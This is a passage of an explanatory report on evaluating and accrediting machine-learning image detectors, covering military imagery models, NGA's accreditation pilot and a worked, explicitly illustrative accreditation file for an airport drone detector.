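A model's history can be lost when it passes from one developer to another. After Google ended its work on Maven, the startup Xnor.ai maintained Google's algorithms for the project until Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and stopped the work. Bateman and Manson report that developers also tried to adapt Maven models built for satellite images to run on drones. An assessor who knew only about the drone images used in the last round of training would have an incomplete understanding of what such a model had learned.

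The military cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The selected models' scores on whatever images it used to choose them probably overstate their performance, just as the top score does when a contractor keeps the best of 20 versions of portal software. The models need a test on images that were not used to choose them.

### Predicting failures from the record

An assessor can describe the intended use in the same terms as the training data and look for matches. For the Air Force program, the comparison would have taken minutes:

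| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | First sensor | Second sensor |
| Angle | Oblique | Nearly vertical |
| Missiles in view | One | Several |

None of the three entries matches, so the developers had no reason to expect the original score to hold. A similar table for Maven in February 2022 would have had no matches for snow and perhaps none for damaged tanks.

The retrained Ukraine models would have needed a new comparison. If most of the new tank images came from the column near Kyiv, they showed tanks in a line, on a road, in late winter. The models might have done worse on tanks scattered through woods in summer. They might also have learned to treat the road as a sign of a tank, as the radar networks did with grass. Nobody has published the composition of the new training set, so these are only examples of questions an assessor could ask with a record of it.

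A mismatch shows that evidence is missing, but not how badly the model will perform. In the ATRNet-STAR radar experiments, a new depression angle hurt performance far more than a new frequency band. Testers should use the record to decide which conditions to test first, but they can't use it to anticipate conditions nobody thought to write down, such as spray on a lens.

Some gaps come from how armed forces handle their data. Maven's founders had access to years of old drone video, but it was stored in cupboards and they couldn't connect it to current systems. When the team wanted to train a model to find submarines, it learned that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission.

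### The accreditation scheme

NGA announced a pilot scheme called the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM) on 3 September 2024. GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is intelligence from imagery and other location data. According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's procedures for developing and testing models. The agency hoped that a standard framework would manage risk, make models more trustworthy and speed up their adoption. It also started a training course for people who write or use such models, which ends with a pledge to do so responsibly.

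NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the scheme could lead to common standards across the Defense Department. He stressed positive identification because a mistake might force the United States or an alliance to apologise (DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*). The agency also manages development of Maven's computer vision models. If it accredits them too, the assessors need to be independent of the people who have to deliver them. Insufficient independence of this kind was a weakness of the radiation portal tests.

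In spring 2026 NGA opened the scheme to companies through a 90-day campaign for computer vision models, which ran until 21 July (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026). *NGA Widens Commercial Access to Satellite Data, AI Analytics* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency increasingly buys models and analysis instead of developing its own systems. It therefore needs some way to compare suppliers. In June 2025 it had already introduced standard disclosures for AI-generated intelligence products. These are useful because they show readers that a model was involved, but they don't replace testing the model.

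NGA does not appear to have published any results from the campaign, so outsiders don't know how many models it accredited or whether it rejected any. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) describes a July notice that asked companies for ideas on future analytic technology and built on the agency's accreditation work. The details are on a classified network.

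### What accrediting a method can show

A review of methods can catch serious faults. Assessors can check whether the developer kept test images separate from training images, verified the labels, recorded which sensors were used and tested at more than one site. A developer who does all this will probably produce better models than one who doesn't.

But the same careful method can produce a good desert model and a poor snow model, depending on the images available. The Air Force program might have passed a review of its code and training procedure. Whether AGAIM would have caught the program's problem depends on whether the assessors require tests in the conditions of use, which NGA's public description doesn't make clear.

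Users may take accreditation to mean more than it does. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that accredited models count as vetted for operational use and could give their makers an advantage when bidding for contracts. A commander in a new theatre might reasonably take "vetted" to mean that somebody had tested the model there.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Suppose a model will find either 95% of vehicles in a given theatre, which is acceptable, or 70%, which isn't. The developer's record gives some initial chance that the model is the good kind. Testers then try it on ten vehicles from ten separate places in the theatre. Bayes' rule gives the updated chance:

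| Chance before the local test | After 10 out of 10 | After 7 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 14% |
| 50% | 95% | 4% |
| 20% | 84% | 1% |

An accredited method might justify a starting figure of 80% instead of 50%, so a good local result would be more convincing. But three misses in ten would outweigh the accreditation. The 80% would have to come from the developer's record in similar theatres. If all the developer's successes were in deserts, the starting figure for a snowy theatre might be nearer 20%.

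Demonstrating a 95% detection rate takes 59 vehicles without a miss, so ten are far too few. The calculation requires fewer because it is based on only two possible detection rates. Even so, a small test in the right theatre can reveal a drop as large as the one reported for Maven, and it could take only hours if the images are available.

### The argument for accrediting each use

*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an early 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief by NGA's former chief AI officer, argues that the government should accredit models for specific uses rather than give them blanket "safe for government" approval. It recommends that testers score a model's accuracy statistically against the variables of the mission environment. It also proposes that general-purpose models might coordinate the work, but that specialised tools that have passed tests for one function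 should carry it out. The article takes its standard from the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which already requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing.

The US military adopted the same principle for simulations in the 1990s, and Maven's results support it. A model with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines has no single accuracy figure that an authority could approve.

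The article also claims that a high-quality model is the safest kind, which is true only if "quality" means quality for the intended use. For example, the model with the best average score can still be the wrong choice for winter.

The main objection is the amount of testing and time required. Two dozen models in five theatres, with separate decisions for summer and winter, would need 240 accreditations. At 59 trials each, that is 14,160 trials, and every retraining would require new ones. In Ukraine the team needed better models within days, and a 90-day review of each version would have left it with models that couldn't recognise tanks.

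NGA could reduce the burden by combining the two approaches. It would review a developer's methods every year or so, and each new model would then need only a short test on recent images from its theatre before analysts relied on it. In an emergency, the authority could accept a weaker result if analysts confirmed every detection, but they would have to examine each one rather than approve it automatically. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's suggestions ("Accept. Accept. Accept.") in rapid succession.

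The local test needs local images, and few may exist before a war. Collecting pictures of Chinese ships in peacetime helps, but in wartime the ships may be damaged, camouflaged or in different formations. The authority would have to list those conditions as untested.

### Army trials on drones

The US Army is developing similar software for drones, which it calls aided target recognition. ExecutiveGov reported in October 2026 that an Army research centre had tried it with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to refine it. The Army trains the models on images from a range of environments so they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. Training on varied images is a sensible response to brittleness, but the report gives no detection or false alarm rates. Bateman and Manson had said in March that automatic target recognition on drones had not yet been successful.

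The next step is a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Yuma is in a desert, so good results there would be weak evidence that the software works in snow or jungle. The Army also wants to install the software on commercial drones, and each new camera would need its own comparison with the training data.

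## An accreditation file for one detector, worked through

No complete accreditation file for a learned threat detector appears to be public. The closest published equivalent is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which sets out the safety evidence for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The file below is for an invented drone detector at an invented airport, and every figure about the detector, its tests and the airport is illustrative.

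### Intended use and threat list

A thermal camera on a mast monitors the sky north of the runway, and a neural network searches its images for drones. When the software raises an alarm, a security officer looks through a separate, steerable camera and decides whether to call the control tower. The statement of intended use also prohibits the detector from closing the runway by itself and officers from treating the absence of an alarm as proof that the sky is clear.

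The threat list covers small multirotor drones (0.25 to 2 kg) and large ones (2 to 15 kg). It leaves out fixed-wing drones because the developers had too few recordings of them, so the airport needs another way to detect those. The airport is mainly worried about careless hobbyists, not people trying to avoid detection, and the file records this because it affects the accreditation decision.

The authority sets three illustrative criteria before any test:

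- The detector finds at least 95% of drones in every condition that the authority accepts.
- It gives no more than two false alarms a week.
- Officers report at least 85% of drones to the tower within a minute.

The time limit is necessary because a correct detection can come too late. SMIRK's software recognised the pedestrian at the earliest possible moment in all 25 test scenarios, but the simulated car still hit the pedestrian in two of them.

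### Operational envelope

| Factor | Inside the envelope (illustrative) | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Small and large multirotors | Fixed-wing drones |
| Distance | 200 to 800 m | Nearer or farther |
| Light | Day and night | Sun directly behind the drone |
| Weather | Clear; rain up to 4 mm an hour; fog with visibility of 500 to 1,000 m | Snow, heavier rain, thicker fog |
| Air temperature | −5 to 30 °C | Colder or hotter |

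The detector has to pass a separate test in each of 12 conditions, which combine two drone sizes, day or night, and three kinds of weather. Within each condition, testers choose the distance and route at random and spread the flights over different temperatures. They can use the coverage measures from the railway work to look for missing combinations.

The airport already measures visibility, rain and temperature, so officers can tell when the weather is outside the envelope, but they can't know the size of an undetected drone.

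### Data record

The data record starts with the provenance of every recording, as it does for the military imagery models. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) also asks developers to specify the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the dataset as a whole.

| Property | Illustrative entry |
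|---|---|
| Relevance: the data resemble the intended use | 80% of recordings come from the same camera model, 20% from an older one |
| Completeness: the data cover the envelope | All 12 conditions appear, but daytime fog comes from only two days |
| Accuracy: the labels are correct | Loggers on the drones give their positions; two people label birds separately |
| Balance: no important group is too small | 70% of recordings show clear weather and 4% show fog |

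An assessor could tell from the entries on completeness and balance that fog needs particular attention in the tests.

The labelling method belongs in the record because it can change a model's measured error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three eye specialists labelled images. The same model's errors fell by 30% when the specialists settled their disagreements through adjudication instead of a majority vote.

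The developers train and tune the network on recordings from five other airfields and check it on recordings from a sixth. A separate team then collects verification data at the airport and keeps it from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues want this team to look for realistic ways to make the network fail.

### Architecture record

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Image detector with 7 million weights, which does not learn during use |
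| Preprocessing | 640 × 512 pixel images, scaled to a fixed temperature range |
| Threshold | A score of at least 0.6 |
| Alarm rule | At least three of five successive images reach the threshold |
| Hardware | Named camera, lens and computer; weights rounded to 8 bits |
| Version | 3.2, with a checksum, a number that reveals any later change to the files |

The alarm rule can affect detection as much as the network does. If the network detects a drone in 80% of images and its errors are independent, it will detect the drone in at least three of five images 94% of the time. Errors in successive images are rarely independent, so the testers measure the detection rate for whole flights, using the complete alarm rule on the installed computer.

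### Detection in twelve conditions

For a single condition, 59 flights without a miss demonstrate a detection rate of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. A detector slightly below 95% still has about a 5% chance of passing, and testing 12 conditions gives it 12 such chances. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 12 bounds is wrong can be as high as

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Testers can keep the total risk to 5% by dividing it among the conditions, which gives each a risk of 0.05/12, or about 0.42%. The number of flights without a miss must then be

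*n* ≥ ln(0.05/12) / ln 0.95 ≈ 106.8.

That means 107 flights in each condition and 1,284 in all, instead of 708. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, works even when the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the errors' separate chances.

The extra flights let the authority accept some conditions and exclude others. If it had committed to rejecting the detector unless all 12 conditions passed, 59 flights in each would have been enough, because a detector with one bad condition would be accepted only if it passed the test for that condition, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

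A detector that finds 99% of drones has only a 34% chance of completing 107 flights without a miss. If the plan allowed up to two misses in 187 flights, the detector's chance of passing a condition would rise to 71%, but the programme would need 2,244 flights in total.

Even the smaller programme is slow because four of its 12 conditions involve fog. Those four need 428 flights, which take 36 foggy days at 12 flights a day, even if flights on the same day count as independent.

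Simulated fog can help testers decide which flights to make. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes adding more and more fog to images of road signs until the detector no longer meets its requirement. Testers could fly mostly in fog near that limit, but they would first have to convert the simulator's fog setting into metres of visibility, because officers can't act on a setting of 0.5. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, likewise prefer results about weather to results about image contrast.

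The results table gives the number of drones detected in 107 flights (illustrative):

| Drone and time | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, day | 107 | 107 | 89 |
| Small, night | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| Large, day | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| Large, night | 107 | 107 | 107 |

In daytime fog, the detector misses 18 small drones and detects 83%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this result, since a detector that finds 95% of drones would miss 18 or more in only about six tests in a million. With the same allowance for 12 conditions, the evidence supports a detection rate of at least about 72%.

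The detector's overall rate is 98.6%, so it would have passed a single criterion for the average. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, would instead require evaluators to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold, and to test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones (ISO/IEC, 2025). At the airport, one such combination might be rain and a dirty lens.

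### False alarms and officers

To measure false alarms, the airport runs the detector when no test drones are flying. If false alarms occur at random with a steady average of *λ* per hour, the chance of having none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). The upper 95% bound is the value of *λ* that makes this chance 5%:

*λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*.

Two false alarms a week is one every 84 hours, so the detector would have to run for about 252 hours, or ten and a half days, without a false alarm. If false alarms do occur, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 9.2 for four.

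The illustrative test lasts 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and produces four false alarms. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 9.2 per 1,000 hours, or about 1.5 a week, so the detector passes.

Three of the four alarms occur in the hour after sunrise, when birds leave their roosts. The test includes 42 such hours, so the upper bound for that hour is 7.8/42, or about 0.18 per morning. The officer on duty at dawn could face up to 1.3 false alarms a week in that hour alone. This bound is valid only if the testers chose the hour before they saw the results, because afterwards they could always find some hour that looked bad by chance.

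A separate test includes the officers. The testers fly 60 drones without warning, and the officers report 57 of them to the tower within a minute. This shows a reporting rate of at least about 88%, above the required 85%. The false alarm test and the officers' test each carry a 5% risk of error, in addition to the 5% for the 12 detection rates.

### Failure modes

For each failure mode, the file adds a warning sign and a remedy to the cause and effect.

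| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog hides a drone | Droplets absorb and scatter its heat radiation | No alarm | Airport's visibility reading falls | Officers patrol or use another sensor |
| Bird looks like a drone | Both are small and warm at a distance | False alarm; officers may start to ignore alarms | Alarms cluster at dawn | Officer checks with the second camera; developers retrain on local birds |
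| Dirty lens | Dust, insects or salt blur the image | Missed drones | A heated plate on the fence looks faint | Staff clean the lens |
| Unfamiliar drone | Its shape or heat pattern is missing from the training data | No alarm | None from this camera; reports from pilots or other airports | Airport tests new models as they go on sale |

How many drones a detector misses because of a failure mode depends on how long the problem lasts and how serious it is. Suppose daytime fog is present for 2% of the year and the detector misses 17% of the drones that arrive in it. If drones arrive at random times, those missed in fog make up about 0.3% of all drones.

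Suppose the lens gets dirty once a month, stays dirty for three days until the next inspection, and causes the detector to miss 20% of drones during that time. This lowers the overall detection rate by about two percentage points, six times as much as fog does. The flight tests would not reveal the problem if the testers kept the lens clean. If the software checks the heated plate every hour and staff clean the lens at once, the loss falls to about 0.03 points.

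The developers have to decide how faint the plate may become before staff clean the lens. Hawkins and colleagues suggest measuring how much blur a network can tolerate, which the developers could do by adding increasing amounts of blur to recorded flights.

Reducing one type of error can increase another. SMIRK has a second network that rejects objects unlike those in its training data. On the independent test images within 80 metres, this check cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. If the airport added a similar filter for birds after the flight tests, it would have to measure the detection rates again.

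The unfamiliar drone is the hardest of the four to notice, because a low score for a drone looks the same as a low score for an empty sky.

### Reject, limit or add a sensor

The authority can't exclude only small drones in daytime fog, because officers don't know what size of drone will arrive. Any limit has to depend on something they can observe, so the authority would have to exclude daytime fog for drones of every size, even though the detector passed its test on large drones in those conditions.

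The detector may have passed in night fog only because that fog was thinner. Average visibility in the test log was 850 metres in the night fogs and 600 metres in the daytime ones. The authority therefore decides that nobody should rely on the detector in any fog. If the log had recorded only "fog", without visibility, the authority would not have known to make this decision.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost or risk (illustrative) |
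|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nobody relies on a detector that failed a test | Officers go back to watching the sky and find about 40% of drones |
| Accept outside fog | The airport has a tested detector for 97% of the year | Officers must patrol in fog, and an intruder could wait for it |
| Require radar as well | The airport may also have protection in fog | The radar costs money, adds false alarms and needs new tests |

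Suppose that a radar finds 80% of small drones in fog. If its misses are independent of the camera's, the two together find

1 − 0.17 × 0.20 = 96.6%.

If the radar finds only drones that the camera also finds, the pair will detect no more than the 83% that the camera detects alone. The airport therefore has to test the two together. Even if the pair detected 96.6% of drones, it would have less than a 3% chance of completing 107 flights without a miss, so the test plan would need more flights and would have to allow some misses.

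The radar also gives three false alarms a week. Together with the camera's average of 0.7, this would exceed the limit of two. If officers responded to the radar only in fog, which occurs 3% of the time, it would add about 0.1 false alarms a week. The rule for switching between sensors would then become part of the architecture record.

In this example, the airport's head of security accepts version 3.2 on the north mast for 12 months, in clear weather and permitted rain. Officers must confirm every alarm. When visibility falls below 1,200 metres, they log the detector as unavailable and start patrols. This threshold includes a margin because fog may be thicker at the mast than at the visibility sensor.

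This choice is reasonable against careless hobbyists, who rarely fly when they can't see their own drone. If the intended use had included deliberate attacks, the authority should have required a tested second sensor.

### Triggers for re-accreditation

| Trigger | Illustrative limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, preprocessing, threshold or alarm rule | Any change | Replay all the hidden recordings; make new flights where results get worse |
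| New camera or lens | Any change | Repeat the flights in every accepted condition |
| New computer | Any change | Replay the recordings on the new computer |
| New drone | A model reaches 5% of local sightings | Fly that model in every accepted condition |
| New place or use | Another mast, or automatic runway closure | Prepare a new file and decision |
| More false alarms | Seven in four weeks | Find the cause and repeat the 1,000-hour test |
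| Missed drone | Any confirmed case | Investigate and update the failure-mode table |
| Expiry | 12 months | Make a new sample of flights and review the whole file |

The limit of seven false alarms in four weeks is a compromise between reacting to chance and missing a real increase. At the measured average of 0.67 a week, seven or more would occur by chance in about 2% of four-week periods, or roughly once in four years. If the true rate rose to 2.5 a week, the airport would have an 87% chance of noticing within four weeks.

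*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* recommends reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, users would also collect representative data and check the network against its original thresholds, at regular intervals that depend on the risk.

A new risk can appear even when the detector has not changed. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis system whose clinical use revealed an unforeseen hazard. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The drone detector could similarly raise a correct alarm but direct the officer to the wrong part of the sky.

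### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. For the drone detector, one part might look like this:

- **Claim:** Version 3.2 finds at least 95% of small drones in rain at night.
- **Evidence:** It found all 107 drones in the test.
- **Argument:** The flights were independent, they represented the rain and drones in the envelope, and the testers used the installed software.

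A reviewer can challenge each part of the argument. For example, if all 107 flights took place on two rainy nights, the test result is still correct but does not support the claim.

Engineers often draw assurance cases as tree diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. They put the main claim at the top and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They attach assumptions and conditions to the claims that depend on them.

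AMLAS provides reusable argument patterns for six stages of developing a learned component. The 2025 framework has three phases for a whole AI system: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The airport's file would fit them as follows:

| Part of the file | AMLAS stage | Phase of the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, threats, envelope | Scoping; safety requirements | Prepare |
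| Data | Data management | Prepare |
| Architecture | Model learning | Prepare |
| Test results | Model verification; deployment | Establish |
| Failure modes | Deployment | Establish |
| Decision | Outside AMLAS | Establish |
| Re-accreditation | Deployment, repeated after each update | Maintain |

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the airport would need other guidance for the steerable camera and the officers' work. The 2025 framework covers the whole system but doesn't specify a required level of performance or an acceptable level of risk. It defines a system as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. A persuasive but mistaken case could meet that definition, which is another reason to set the criteria before the tests.

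International standards could help with the methods for collecting evidence. The draft of ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which includes statistical analysis and benchmarking. ISO/IEC (2025) describes these methods as a complement to testing. For the drone detector, they would apply to the simulated fog, while the flights would come under a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which bases testing on the risks of each system (ISO/IEC, 2025).

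The airport could not yet cite 42119-3 as a finished standard. The final draft went back to the committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) listed a second draft in February. The 2025 draft does not prescribe a single approach for all AI systems, so the airport would still have to justify its choice of methods.

### The paperwork objection

Critics can object that such a file becomes paperwork that developers complete to satisfy an assessor, without improving the detector. It may also take a lot of work. The SMIRK file has 34 parts and came out of a two-year project, yet it covers only clear days on simulated country roads, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete the file.

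A complete file can also contain mistakes. SMIRK's written requirements allow at most 1% of short image sequences to have more than one miss, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. In the independent test, with the check for unfamiliar objects switched on, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss. The system therefore met the table's limit but not the written requirement. The project had formally inspected its requirements, yet the developers concluded that the system met all of them.

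SMIRK is also worse at detecting partly hidden pedestrians than its overall score suggests. The network found 98% of all pedestrians but only 84% of partly hidden ones, and the extra check lowered the second figure to 78%. Partly hidden pedestrians accounted for only 1,031 of the 208,884 test images, so they had little effect on the overall score. The developers did record the weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour.

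One reply is that readers can find these problems because the requirements and results are both public.

The file may also need less writing than it first appears. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* proposes linking to existing safety, security and test reports instead of rewriting them. At present, separate review offices can make developers repeat tests or write several versions of the same report. AMLAS's argument patterns save work too, though Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

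These replies do not prove that assurance cases make systems safer. Paterson and colleagues point to several projects that have applied AMLAS, but they are still evaluating how effective it is. They also list open questions that matter for the drone detector, including how to define precise safety requirements and how to justify the choice of data.

An authority can at least cut entries that could not affect its decision. The visibility readings belong in the airport's file because they led the authority to exclude night fog. A general statement of the manufacturer's commitment to responsible AI would not have changed the decision, so it can be left out.

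Assessors can also pick entries at random and try to reproduce them from the stored recordings and logs. If 10% of the entries were wrong, checking ten would give a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake, and checking 29 would give a 95% chance.
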